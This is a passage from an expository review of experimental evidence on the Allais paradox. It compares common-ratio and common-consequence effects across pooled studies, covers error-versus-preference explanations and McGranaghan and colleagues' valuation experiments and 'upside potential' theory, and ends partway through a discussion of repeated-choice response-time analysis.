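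Blavatskyy and colleagues found 24 articles in their common-ratio search, eight more in those articles' references, and another seven through readers of a draft. They excluded experiments without a riskless option, experiments with losses or non-monetary prizes, and experiments in which different people faced the two choices. Because they needed to know how each person answered both questions, they also had to leave out the most famous common-ratio experiment, Kahneman and Tversky's, whose raw data are lost. They included Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence experiment in the other pool, but had to reconstruct the data from published percentages. The reconstruction gave a count of minus three for people who made the reverse violation, which Blavatskyy and colleagues changed to zero.

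The published common-consequence study includes 81 experiments from 29 articles, while the accepted manuscript includes 83 from 30. Two rows in the manuscript's table, covering 205 people in Uganda, repeat the results of two other rows under a second article by the same researchers. Removing them gives the published totals, so 81 is the right count.

### Who counts as showing an effect

Each person in these experiments gives one of four pairs of answers. Two are consistent with expected utility, and the other two are the standard violation (A, then D) and the reverse violation (the riskier option, then C).

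To classify an experiment, Blavatskyy and colleagues use a statistic that John Conlisk proposed in 1989. If s is the share of people who make the standard violation, v the share who make the reverse one, and n the number of people, it is

z = (s − v) / √{[s + v − (s − v)²] / (n − 1)}.

The numerator is the net effect, which also equals the share choosing the sure option in the first choice minus the share choosing C in the second. The denominator is the standard error of the net effect. A z near zero means the two violations are about equally common. The classifications match a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a z above about 1.64 counts as a standard effect and one below about −1.64 as a reverse effect.

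| | Common ratio | Common consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 143 | 81 |
| Articles | 39 | 29 |
| Observations | 14,909 | 8,947 |
| Standard effect | 85 (59.4%) | 38 (46.9%) |
| No effect | 43 (30.1%) | 27 (33.3%) |
| Reverse effect | 15 (10.5%) | 16 (19.8%) |

On this count, the common-ratio effect is the more robust of the two. But the categories are crude, because they don't reflect how many people violated the axiom. In one laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, 4 of 79 students made the standard common-consequence violation and none made the reverse. With z = 2.04, the experiment counts as a standard effect, although 95% of the students obeyed the axiom. In a small experiment by Colin Camerer, 6 of 20 people made the standard violation and 6 made the reverse. Most of them violated the axiom, but the experiment counts as showing no effect because z is zero.

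Small experiments also often fall in the middle category, "no effect", because they rarely reach significance. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker contributed 15 of the 143 common-ratio designs, nearly all with 52 people. Twelve of the 15 count as "no effect", and they make up more than a quarter of the common-ratio designs in that category. Yet across all 15, the standard violation outnumbered the reverse one by 235 to 149.

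Counting people is therefore better. If we add up the rows of the two tables and correct one misprint, discussed below, about 42% of common-ratio observations violate the axiom, against 38% of common-consequence observations. MacCrimmon and Larsson's claim was about the rate of violation, which differs little between the two. The direction of the violations differs much more. Standard violations outnumber reverse ones by about three to one in common-ratio experiments, but by only three to two in common-consequence experiments.

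### What moves each effect

Both studies also use a regression with one observation per person to estimate how features of an experiment change the probability of each of the four answer patterns. The next table gives the estimates for the standard violation, in percentage points.

| Change in the design | Common ratio | Common consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle prize closer to the high prize, by a tenth of the high prize | +1.5 | +2.2 |
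| Hypothetical prizes ten times as large | +2.5 | +4.4 |
| Simple lotteries instead of compound or frequency formats | +21 | +14 |
| r lower by 0.1 | +5.4 | Not estimated |

All of these correlations hold when the standard errors allow for similarities among experiments from the same country (common ratio) or the same article (common consequence). But the experiments differ in many ways at once, so it also helps to look at studies that changed one thing at a time.

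**Size of the prizes.** Huck and Müller gave Allais's common-consequence problem to a representative sample of the Dutch population. With hypothetical prizes in the millions, 34% made the standard violation and 16% the reverse one. With a high prize worth about $28, the figures were 15% and 6% when the money was hypothetical, and 19% and 7% when it was real. Violations were therefore much less common with small prizes, but making those prizes real changed the rates little. The pooled data can't easily separate these two effects because real prizes in the millions are too expensive to offer. The regression associates real incentives with fewer standard common-consequence violations, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant once the standard errors allow for similarities within an article.

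Larger real prizes are associated with more standard violations in common-consequence experiments and fewer in common-ratio experiments. I would not base a theory on this difference, because the common-ratio estimate is also no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

**Distance between the prizes.** Blavatskyy ran a common-ratio experiment in 2010 with p = 0.75, r = 1/3 and a high prize of $40, and varied only the middle prize. With a middle prize of $35, 14 of 93 people made the standard violation and 6 made the reverse one. Reverse violations were more common at $30, with 9 standard and 23 reverse, and at $15, with 5 and 31. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that prizes close together make the choice harder and so produce more violations. Part of the explanation may be that the standard violation requires choosing the sure option, which few people do when the gamble is much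 more attractive. When Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva offered 80 people a sure $5 or a 98% chance of $25, 77 took the gamble.

Violation rates vary with how the lotteries are presented. A frequency format describes chances as counts, such as tickets out of a hundred, and a compound format splits a lottery into stages. Conlisk's basic common-consequence problem produced 44% standard and 7% reverse violations. When he split the same problem into three steps, it produced 11% standard and 17% reverse violations. Jonathan Leland and colleagues found something similar for the common-ratio test with Kahneman and Tversky's values of p and r. Of 137 people, 54 made the standard violation with a minimal display and 11 with a display designed to be more transparent.

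The regression estimates for presentation (21 and 14 points) are hard to compare, though, because Blavatskyy and colleagues code two studies as frequency formats in the common-ratio data but as simple lotteries in the common-consequence data. One study is by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, and the other is by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden.

Leland and colleagues also varied the probabilities by changing r. With the minimal display, the number of standard common-ratio violations rose from 24 at r = 0.75 to 36 at 0.50, 54 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.05. Reverse violations never exceeded 5.

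In common-consequence experiments, the pattern of violations depends especially on how the riskier option divides probability between the extreme outcomes. In Allais's problem, B′ moves 11 percentage points away from the middle prize, 10 of them to the high prize. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that a more even split makes the reverse violation more common but hardly changes the rate of the standard violation. In Blavatskyy's 2013 experiment, where 25 points went to each extreme, 3 of 70 people made the standard violation and 31 made the reverse one.

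They explain this by similarity. In Allais's second choice, the chances of winning are 10% and 11%, which look nearly the same, so people choose the bigger prize. With an even split (p = 0.5), D has only half C's chance of winning, a difference people notice. The corresponding estimate for p in the common-ratio data is not statistically significant after adjustment for similarities within countries.

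Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox a "fragile empirical finding". They are slightly less sceptical of the common-ratio effect, and accept that finding the standard effect in 85 of 143 designs could be read as strong evidence against expected utility. But they reserve judgement because the results would have been different if researchers had favoured other designs. This is a fair warning about averages, but it does not reconcile the results with expected utility, which predicts no systematic violations in either direction under any of these designs.

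### Sorting the same data by p and r

McGranaghan and colleagues merged the two datasets and described every experiment using the same two parameters, p and r. Coverage was narrow, since 48 of the 143 common-ratio experiments used Kahneman and Tversky's values and 34 of the 81 common-consequence experiments used Allais's.

The net common-ratio effect is 30.48 points at the canonical values and 19.00 elsewhere. The net common-consequence effect is 17.40 points at the canonical values and −3.05 elsewhere, so away from Allais's numbers the average effect goes in the opposite direction.

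McGranaghan and colleagues also report overall means of 19.25 points for common ratio and 8.64 for common consequence. These means weight every experiment equally, while the split figures weight experiments by their number of participants. This is why the overall common-ratio mean is so close to 19.00 even though it includes 48 experiments at around 30. Weighted by participants, the overall means are about 22.0 for common ratio and 7.8 for common consequence.

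The 30.48 figure also reflects a misprint. In the common-ratio table, the row for a study by Tabea Herrmann and colleagues lists 12 reverse violations, but the row adds up to its stated total of 778 people only if the number is 127. The study's z statistic also fits 127. With that correction, the canonical common-ratio effect is 27.6 points.

| Experiments | People | Standard violation | Reverse violation | Net effect |
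|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, canonical values | 5,174 | 38% | 11% | 27.6 |
| Common ratio, other values | 9,735 | 29% | 10% | 19.0 |
| Common consequence, canonical values | 4,726 | 26% | 9% | 17.4 |
| Common consequence, other values | 4,221 | 19% | 22% | −3.1 |

The last row shows that people violated the axiom more often away from Allais's numbers (41%) than at them (35%). The net effect disappears because the violations are in opposite directions and cancel out, so a figure near zero doesn't mean that people obeyed the axiom.

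The net effect away from Allais's values is negative only because of one article. Baillon and colleagues ran four common-consequence designs with p between 0.44 and 0.5, in which 280 of 622 answers were reverse violations and 32 were standard ones. Without those four designs, the net effect is about +3 points. The same article includes five common-ratio designs at Kahneman and Tversky's values, with a net effect of 33 points in the standard direction. Anyone who compared the two tests using that article alone would find a very large difference, but could not tell how much of it came from the change in p and r.

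In McGranaghan and colleagues' regressions, lowering p by 0.1 reduces the net common-consequence effect by about 5 points. It reduces the net common-ratio effect by about 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lowering r by 0.1 raises the common-ratio effect by about 6 points and the common-consequence effect by 4 to 5 points.

### The two tests at the same numbers

The asymmetry between the two tests appears smaller when both use the same p and r. Six common-consequence experiments, with 350 people in total, use Kahneman and Tversky's p = 0.80 and r = 0.25. Their net effect is 19 points, compared with 27.6 in the common-ratio experiments at those values. The gap is therefore about 9 points, down from 14 in the pools as a whole. This estimate is rough and could easily be off by several points, because the common-consequence sample is small and prizes and formats differ on both sides.

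At p = 0.5 the gap is far larger. The 24 common-consequence designs have a net effect of −6 points, while the 18 common-ratio designs have a net effect of +37. Michael Birnbaum's web experiment supplies most of the people in the common-ratio group, but the net effect is still +21 without it. So the numbers experimenters chose largely determine the size of the asymmetry, but they do not create it. Allais's own numbers, with p above 0.9, make the common-consequence effect more likely to appear. If experimenters had copied a problem with p = 0.5 instead, textbooks might now describe a reverse common-consequence effect.

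Connected problems give a cleaner comparison because the same people take both tests at the same p and r. McGranaghan and colleagues identify four studies in the pools that include connected problems, two of them apparently by accident.

- In Chew and Waller's set with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, standard violations outnumbered reverse ones by 16 to 6 in the common-ratio test. In the common-consequence test, reverse violations outnumbered standard ones by 11 to 3.
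- In their set with p = 0.80 and r = 0.25, again with 56 people, both effects were in the standard direction, by 23 to 5 for common ratio and 18 to 12 for common consequence.
- Loomes and Sugden's data allow eight comparisons, and the net common-ratio effect is larger in all of them. In the most lopsided case, with p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, it is +39 points against −2.
- Michael Burke and colleagues had 50 people and found a net effect of 28 points for common ratio and 18 for common consequence.
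- Ian Bateman and Alistair Munro found a larger common-ratio effect in one group of 76 people. In another group of 34, both effects were practically zero.

In Chew and Waller's first set, eighteen more people chose A over B than chose A over B′, so some people who turned down the plain gamble B chose the blend B′.

None of these connected problems uses Allais's p and r, so they cannot show whether the asymmetry holds at those values. In *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) have registered a study that will cover much more of the probability triangle.

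### Errors that look like preferences

A less interesting explanation for a larger common-ratio effect is that mistakes are more likely when the options are close in expected utility, as Loomes points out. The options are closer in the second choice than in the first only in the common-ratio test.

In George Wu's 1994 experiment, 94% of 206 people chose a hypothetical sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and 61% chose a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000. The net effect of 33 points (z = 8.94) is one of the clearest common-ratio effects in the pool. But expected-utility maximisers who all preferred the safer option in both choices could produce the same percentages by making mistakes. They would have to choose the riskier option 6% of the time in the first choice, where the gap between the options was large, and 39% of the time in the second, where it was small. In a connected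 common-consequence test, the same people would make mistakes equally often in both choices, and the net effect would be zero. Errors alone could therefore produce an asymmetry much like the one in the pooled data.

Blavatskyy and colleagues lean towards a version of this view. They find that consistent, cautious answers are more common when real prizes are large, and suggest that people choose this way when they have a reason to concentrate. The estimate behind that suggestion also loses statistical significance after the adjustment for similarities within countries.

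Errors of this kind cannot explain all the results. They should leave common-consequence tests balanced, yet Wu's 206 people also showed a net common-consequence effect of 23 points in a problem with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500, and Baillon and colleagues found a strong effect in the opposite direction. Errors should also pull the second choice towards an even split, but in Blavatskyy's 2010 experiment with a middle prize of $30, the second choice was further from an even split than the first. Of 93 people, 67 chose A in the first choice and 81 chose C in the second.

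## What people's valuations show

Mistakes alone can produce a common-ratio effect in people's choices. One way to tell a preference from a mistake is to ask people to state amounts of money as well as make choices. Christina McGranaghan, Charles Sprenger and other economists have done this in two large experiments. In the second, they ran both Allais tests on the same people at the same p and r.

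### What equal errors do to each test

Take someone who obeys expected utility and makes errors of the same typical size in every choice. Suppose A is better than B for this person by a gap of 1, and r is 0.25. The gap between C and D is then 0.25, and so is the gap between A and B′. In the logit model, which economists often use to describe errors, the chance of picking the better option is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

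A gap of zero gives 50%, and a very large gap gives almost 100%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who prefers B to A by the same amount.

| Choice | Size of the gap | Share choosing the safer option if A is better | Share choosing the safer option if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| A or B′ | 0.25 | 56% | 44% |
| C or D | 0.25 | 56% | 44% |

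An experimenter who gave the common-ratio test to a large group of people like the first person would find a net effect of 17 points, although nobody in the group has a common-ratio preference. The common-consequence test would correctly show no effect. The experimenter would also find a false mixture effect of 17 points, because more people would mistakenly pick B′ over A than would mistakenly pick B over A.

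All the false effects change direction with people like the second one. The experimenter controls this by setting the high prize, H, since raising it makes B more attractive. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculate that an average of 67% of people chose A over B in the 143 pooled common-ratio designs, so experimenters have mostly picked problems in which equal errors would produce the standard effect.

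### Amounts instead of choices

In a valuation task, the experimenter leaves one number blank, such as the high prize in B, and the person fills in the amount that would make the two options equally good. People's errors can cancel out in this task. Suppose someone's true amount is $35 for both the A-or-B pair and the C-or-D pair. Their answers are too high or too low equally often, by $2 for the first pair and $8 for the second. Both sets of answers average $35, so their common-ratio measure correctly averages zero. If the same person had to choose between the options with a high prize of $30, they would pick A over B every time but C over D only half the time.

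McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, used this method with 900 people online and found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. The same people also made paired choices, which showed how error can generate a common-ratio effect even in people who don't have the preference. In most of the valuation tasks, people stated the middle prize instead of the high one. The common ratio was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and the size and direction of the measure depended on the numbers in the problem, especially r. The finding therefore applies to the range of problems as a whole, and there may still be a real preference in some of them.

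An earlier experiment had found that the common-ratio pattern depends on how people are asked. In *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (2017), Schneider and Shor had 158 people choose between the options, put a price on each, and rate how happy each would make them. Choices most often followed Allais's pattern, prices most often followed expected value, and happiness ratings most often favoured the safer option in both pairs. Schneider and Shor think a dual-process theory, in which intuition and calculation both influence a decision, best explains the results.

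They also report that nobody showed Allais's pattern in all three tasks, and call this a new paradox for the leading theories. That claim may be too strong. If 40% of people showed the pattern in choices and 15% in each of the other tasks, and their answers in the three tasks were unrelated, we would expect only one or two of the 158 people to show it every time. The change in the most common answer is better evidence that choices and prices don't measure the same thing. Their pricing task differed from McGranaghan and colleagues' valuations because people priced each option separately instead of adjusting one option until it matched another.

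### Which test is fair?

Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute both halves of the argument for valuations. They first object to the equal-error model, which adds a random amount to the value of each lottery as a whole. In that model, a person's preferences at any given moment almost never satisfy expected utility, and the person sometimes picks a plainly worse option. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's random expected utility avoids both problems by letting the utility of money vary from moment to moment. Every momentary preference then obeys the independence axiom, so the same share of people should choose A over B as choose C over D. If errors work that way, the ordinary common-ratio test is fair.

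Valuations also have a weakness under the equal-error model, because errors in utility do not translate evenly into errors in dollars. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money, with H = $30, p = 0.8 and r = 0.4. Without error, B is worth a sure $19.20 to them. If an error adds or subtracts 0.5 units of utility with equal chances, the average stated amount is $19.45. In the scaled-down task, the same error is divided by r, and the average becomes $20.76. The person therefore appears to have a common-ratio preference of $1.31. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove more generally that, when p is above one half, for any two average amounts there is some utility function and some pattern of errors that reconciles them with expected utility.

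This shows that average valuations cannot refute expected utility without further assumptions. It does less to explain the 2024 result, in which McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference. In the example, where people name the middle prize as they did in most of the 2024 tasks, the bias creates such a preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter version of the choice test. Expected utility fails this "strong" test only if majorities choose A over B and D over C, or B over A and C over D. Errors can reduce a 73% share to 56%, but in their models errors cannot push a person's share below one half. By this standard, 41% of the 143 pooled designs show a common-ratio effect and 7% show a reverse effect. In the 2024 experiment's own choices, both figures are 10%.

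Low rates like these are compatible with a real preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory across 3,645 combinations of prizes, p and r. The person chose A and then D in only 383 of them. In all the others, one option was attractive enough to be chosen both times. To see the effect, an experimenter has to pick problems where the options are similarly attractive, which earlier studies did and the 2024 experiment often did not.

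The strong test can mislead when the data come from a group, because the group can fail it even if nobody in it violates expected utility. Suppose that everyone obeys the theory apart from logit errors, and that 70% of the group prefer A to B by a gap of 1 while the other 30% prefer B to A by a gap of 4. With r = 0.25, 52% of choices in the first pair are for A, but only 47% in the second pair are for C, so the group fails the test. McGranaghan and colleagues also warn that mixed groups can produce majorities that switch.

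A test that accepts any result that some mixture of error-prone people might produce would almost never reject expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on a person who follows prospect theory. This permissive test detected the violation in 3 of them, and the strong test detected it in 9,727. To do better, an experimenter needs both kinds of answer from the same people.

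### Three amounts from each person

McGranaghan and colleagues registered their second experiment in August 2022, with a planned sample of 2,100, and ran it that October. The paper followed in February 2026. They recruited 2,102 participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants were 18 to 31 years old and lived in the United States or Western Europe, which made them similar to the students in earlier experiments. Everyone received $5, and one in five also received the outcome of one of their decisions, picked at random.

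The experiment combined four values of p (0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9) with five values of r (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8) to give 20 connected problems. Each person faced four, one for each p, and about 420 people answered each problem. The middle prize was always $30 times p, so someone who cared only about average winnings would have named a high prize of $30 in every task.

People answered using price lists. The safer option was the same in every row, while the high prize in the riskier option rose by a dollar per row, from M to M plus $50. Each person marked the row where they switched from the safer option to the riskier one. They did this for A-or-B, A-or-B′ and C-or-D, which gave all three indifference amounts.

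Participants also answered many of the lists twice, with at least three other tasks in between. The researchers used a separate C-or-D answer for each of the two Allais measures. With a single shared answer, one slip would have pushed both measures in the same direction. The correlation between first and second answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.73 across the problems, so the answers were noisy but far from random.

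The next table gives the average common-ratio measure, followed by the average common-consequence measure, in dollars. Expected utility predicts zero everywhere.

| | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 5.7 / −10.6 | 6.5 / −4.8 | 6.4 / 1.7 | 6.0 / 1.4 |
| r = 0.2 | 3.5 / −5.7 | 4.6 / −3.7 | 3.0 / −0.1 | 4.2 / 3.4 |
| r = 0.3 | 2.0 / −5.1 | 4.1 / −2.7 | 6.3 / 2.9 | 2.2 / 2.5 |
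| r = 0.5 | −0.9 / −7.8 | −0.2 / −5.2 | 0.9 / −0.1 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.6 / −2.4 | −0.6 / −0.8 | −1.9 / −1.3 | 0.5 / 1.5 |

The common-ratio measure depends on r but hardly at all on p. It is positive and statistically significant in all twelve problems where r is 0.3 or less, and it mostly disappears when r is higher. This result is more favourable to a common-ratio preference than the 2024 result, partly because the earlier experiment had no problems with r = 0.1.

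The common-consequence measure depends on p instead, increasing by about $1.40 on average for each 0.1 increase in p. At p = 0.3 and p = 0.5 it is negative for every r, so people were more willing to take a risk when the sure payment was available. At p = 0.9 the averages are positive but small, and the median is zero for every r.

The pooled experiments had no connected problems at Allais's own values, but this experiment has some close to them, at p = 0.9 and r = 0.1. There the common-ratio measure is $6.00, while the common-consequence measure is $1.39, which is not significantly different from zero. The asymmetry therefore persists even where the common-consequence effect is most expected.

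The results agree less well with the pooled data on r. In the pooled experiments, common-consequence effects were larger when r was lower, but here r has little effect on them. This may be because many of the pooled experiments with a low r were copies of Allais's problem, and also differed from the rest in other ways.

The gap between the two measures equals the mixture measure, so people must on average have liked mixtures. They did in most of the problems, and most strongly when p and r were small. At p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, people required $11 less to accept the mixture B′ than to accept B. At p = 0.9 this preference had mostly disappeared, except when r was 0.1.

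For example, the middle prize is $15 in the problem with p = 0.5 and r = 0.2. B is a 50% chance of H, and B′ combines a 10% chance of H with an 80% chance of $15. On average, people required about $38 to accept B, $29 to accept B′ and $33 to accept D. The common-ratio measure is therefore $5, the common-consequence measure is −$4 and the mixture measure is $9.

If the experimenter set the high prize at $31, someone with exactly these amounts would choose A over B, B′ over A, and C over D. They would pass the common-ratio test and commit a reverse common-consequence violation.

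Echenique and Tserenjigmid's bias does not appear to explain the pattern. With equal errors and a curved utility function, the answers for B′ and D come out too high, because this experiment asked for the high prize and the errors for those options are larger in dollars. That would lower the common-ratio and mixture measures but would not affect the common-consequence measure. The common-ratio and mixture measures were still positive, and the common-consequence measure was far from zero at low p.

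Other critics of price lists argue that people's answers drift towards the middle of the list. All three lists in a problem cover the same range of prizes, so if every answer drifted equally, the differences between answers would be unaffected. The differences could still be biased if people drifted further on the more confusing tasks, so it helps that McGranaghan and colleagues also collected choices.

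### Choices by the same people

After the price lists, each participant made 24 choices with the same values of p and r as the lists. McGranaghan and colleagues used a pilot study to pick six high prizes for each p. Three were low enough for most people to prefer the safer options, and three were high enough for most to prefer the riskier ones. Errors should then create false effects in both directions that roughly cancel.

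The choices led to the same conclusions as the valuations. Across all 20 problems, the net common-ratio effect was 10 points, the common-consequence effect was −6 and the mixture effect was 16. The common-ratio effect was 17 points near Kahneman and Tversky's values and 10 elsewhere. The common-consequence effect was 8 points near Allais's values and −7 elsewhere. The effects near these values were smaller than those in the pooled experiments at the same values, as expected if earlier experimenters had favoured high prizes that let errors add to the standard effects.

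Linking people's valuations to their choices also provides a check on the equal-error model. Errors matter more in a choice if people pick the option they value less even when the high prize is far from their stated amount. The model predicts that errors matter least in A-or-B and equally in A-or-B′ and C-or-D. In the data, errors did matter least in A-or-B, but they mattered more in A-or-B′ than in C-or-D. This second result is less certain, because the difference appears only after a statistical adjustment for errors in the valuations.

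If that ranking is right, errors can bias the common-consequence test too. When most people prefer the safer options, extra mistakes in the choice between A and B′ reduce the share choosing A and create a false reverse effect. When most prefer the riskier options, the same mistakes create a false standard effect.

The valuations don't fit the equal-error model either. At r = 0.1, equal errors in utility would make the errors for D about ten times as large in dollars as the errors for B, but the estimated ratio never exceeds 1.6. Part of the reason may be that the lists cover only $50, which leaves no room for very large errors. Even so, the logit table is best read as a demonstration of what error can do, not as a description of how these people erred.

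Choices and valuations still disagreed in a way that matters for comparing the tests. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Researchers usually conclude that people are more cautious when choosing between bets than when valuing them. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, re-examined that conclusion using 323 older experiments and the data from McGranaghan and colleagues' two studies.

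O'Donoghue and colleagues first argue that people's choices and the amounts they state can disagree even if their preferences stay the same. Someone who slightly prefers the safer option might choose it 60% of the time but state amounts that favour it 80% of the time, just because their choices are noisier. When the researchers allowed for this difference in noise, between 80% and 90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences.

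A more sensitive analysis used the link between each person's choices and valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The direction depended on the type of problem:

- Between a sure amount and a lottery with two outcomes, such as A-or-B, people were more cautious in choices.
- Between a sure amount and a lottery with three outcomes, such as A-or-B′, they were more cautious in valuations.
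- Between two lotteries with two outcomes each, such as C-or-D, there was no consistent difference.

Extra caution in A-or-B enlarges the common-ratio effect in choices, while reduced caution in A-or-B′ shrinks the common-consequence effect. Consistent with this, when McGranaghan and colleagues used people's valuations to predict their choices, people showed the common-ratio effect more often than predicted and the common-consequence effect less often. Almost all the pooled evidence comes from choices, so the difference between the two tests in people's underlying preferences is probably smaller than that evidence suggests. But the tests still differ in valuations, where the common-ratio measure averaged $2.74 and the common-consequence measure averaged −$1.72.

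### How many people fit the averages

Group averages may describe few individuals. McGranaghan and colleagues classified the 4,204 cases that had all three separate measures, two cases from each person, by whether each measure was positive, zero or negative, which gives 27 possible patterns. Only 21.0% of cases showed both standard Allais preferences. The most common pattern, a common-ratio preference with a reverse common-consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, accounted for just 14.6%.

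Some of this variety must be error. Fourteen of the 27 patterns are impossible for anyone with three fixed indifference amounts, because they order the amounts inconsistently, for example with the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. They can occur only because the researchers used separate answers for each measure. These patterns made up 26% of cases, compared with an expected 52% if all 27 were equally likely.

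The repeated answers allow a more precise estimate. If a person's errors on two occasions are unrelated, what the two answers share reflects a preference. On that assumption, lasting differences between people explain 61% of the variation in the amounts for B, 58% for B′ and 48% for D, and error explains the rest. The Allais and mixture measures subtract one noisy amount from another, which leaves less signal, so preferences explain only 31% of the variation in each Allais measure and 25% in the mixture measure. These figures may be too high, because someone who misread the task in the same way twice would appear to have a stable preference.

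McGranaghan and colleagues then simulated the patterns that people would have shown without error. Four patterns covered about 73% of the simulated preferences, compared with 44% of the actual responses:

- a liking for mixtures, with both Allais preferences reversed
- a liking for mixtures, with a common-ratio preference and a reverse common-consequence preference
- a liking for mixtures, with both standard Allais preferences
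- a dislike of mixtures, with both standard Allais preferences

The second pattern remained the most common. Removing the errors made the results clearer, but people still differed in which pattern they showed. A single test is therefore weak evidence about a person's preferences, and the choice of p and r changes which pattern is most likely to appear.

### Upside potential

Because no existing theory fitted these results, McGranaghan and colleagues proposed a new one. They suggest that people sort outcomes into winning and not winning, and then care about two things besides expected utility: the total chance of winning something, and how good the winnings are. The value of a lottery is

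expected utility + (chance of winning anything) × (sum of probability × k(prize) over the winning prizes),

where k is a function that measures the appeal of each prize as a win. In these experiments every positive amount counts as a win and zero does not.

For a lottery with one prize, the second term, upside value, contains the square of the chance of winning. An 80% chance of a prize keeps only 64% of its upside value, which makes people cautious when the alternative is certain. Multiplying both options' chances of winning by r multiplies expected utility by r but upside value by r². Upside value, the source of the caution, therefore shrinks faster than expected utility, which produces a common-ratio preference.

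The blend B′ is instead attractive because it almost always pays something and also offers a small chance of the high prize. We can show this numerically with the earlier problem, where p = 0.5, r = 0.2 and the middle prize is $15. We assume that the utility of money equals its dollar amount and that k is 40 for $15, 128 for $31 and 144 for $38. These illustrative values roughly reproduce the average valuations.

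| Option | Value when H = $31 | Value when H = $38 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| B | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| B′ | 55.4 | 57.6 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| D | 4.4 | 5.2 |

At $38, A and B are equally good, and B′ is better than either. Its expected utility is 15.8. Its upside adds another 41.8, which is the 90% chance of winning something multiplied by the sum for its winning prizes, 0.1 × 144 + 0.8 × 40 = 46.4. At $31, the person chooses B′ over A but C over D, which is the reverse common-consequence violation that is hard to explain with other theories.

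The theory permits the four common patterns of preference and three borderline cases between them. These seven patterns cover 81% of the simulated preferences. The theory allows four of the six possible rankings of three unequal amounts, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The theory rules out only the two rankings that combine a reverse common-ratio preference with a dislike of mixtures.

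The theory's close fit to the 60 average valuations (three for each of the 20 problems) is a better argument for it. The theory explains 76% of the variation in them with a flexible, five-parameter k, and 52% with a simpler, S-shaped k that has three parameters. Cumulative prospect theory explains 25%, even with a flexible weighting curve that can jump at zero and at one. The algebra of the two tests shows that an unusual curve can produce the right signs, but it evidently cannot match the sizes very well. All these figures come from the same data that suggested the theory, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform in a new experiment.

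McGranaghan and colleagues also tested a prediction they derived from the theory. If the utility of money is roughly linear, people who are cautious in A-or-B should have a common-ratio preference, and people who seek risk there should have the reverse. In the data, 69% of the cautious cases had a common-ratio preference, and 55% of the risk-seeking cases had the reverse. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but the test is weak because a high stated amount in A-or-B both makes someone look cautious and increases their common-ratio measure. Some association would therefore appear even if the theory were false.

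Some of the older evidence is hard to reconcile with the theory. Some experiments found a common-ratio effect when both options in each pair had the same expected value. Upside potential can explain that only if ordinary utility rises by more with each extra dollar, whereas economists usually assume it rises by less. The attraction to B′ also seems to conflict with findings that people avoid lotteries with more outcomes. McGranaghan and colleagues reply that those experiments split one prize into two similar prizes rather than blending a gamble with a sure payment. Their theory predicts that people will dislike such splits wherever k flattens out as prizes grow.

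It is also unclear how to apply the theory outside this experiment. It needs a rule for which outcomes count as winning when the worst outcome is not zero, and it does not yet cover losses. The function k may change with the size of the prizes. Winning $30 may be exciting when the other prizes are of similar size, but much less so when they are ten times as large.

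## What repeated choices by people and monkeys show

Repeating a choice, like asking for valuations, can help separate preferences from mistakes. Someone who takes the sure payment ten of the eleven times they face the same choice probably prefers it. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) ran both Allais tests this way on 115 students at the University of Zurich. Each student faced each of 18 pairs of lotteries 11 times, with at least two other choices between repetitions, and received the outcome of one randomly selected choice.

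Twelve of the 18 pairs made up the two tests, and the other six were intermediate versions. Across the twelve test pairs, students gave the same answer all 11 times in 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

### Fast choices and slow choices

The obvious way to analyse such data, counting which option a student picked more often, can misidentify the option the student prefers if errors are lopsided. Suppose D is better than C by 1 unit of utility. In 80% of repetitions an error adds 2 units to C's utility, and in the other 20% an error subtracts 8. The errors average zero, but the student picks C 80% of the time.

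Response times would reveal the problem. People decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In this example C is only ever ahead by 1, while D is ahead by 9 whenever the person picks it, so the few choices of D would be the fastest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore conclude that someone prefers C only if this condition holds for every time t:

(share of choices for C) × (share of those made within t seconds) ≥ (share of choices for D) × (share of those made within t seconds)

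If we sort the person's choices from fastest to slowest and keep a running count of each option, C must never have the lower count.

1. On each repetition, the person compares the options with some error. The difference they perceive is the true difference in utility plus an error that averages zero, and they pick whichever option seems better.
2. The larger the perceived difference, the faster the choice. The choices made within t seconds are therefore those in which the perceived difference was larger than some amount.
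3. If C never falls behind, then perceived differences larger than any given amount favour C at least as often as they favour D.
4. The average perceived difference must then favour C. Because the errors average zero, this average is the true difference.

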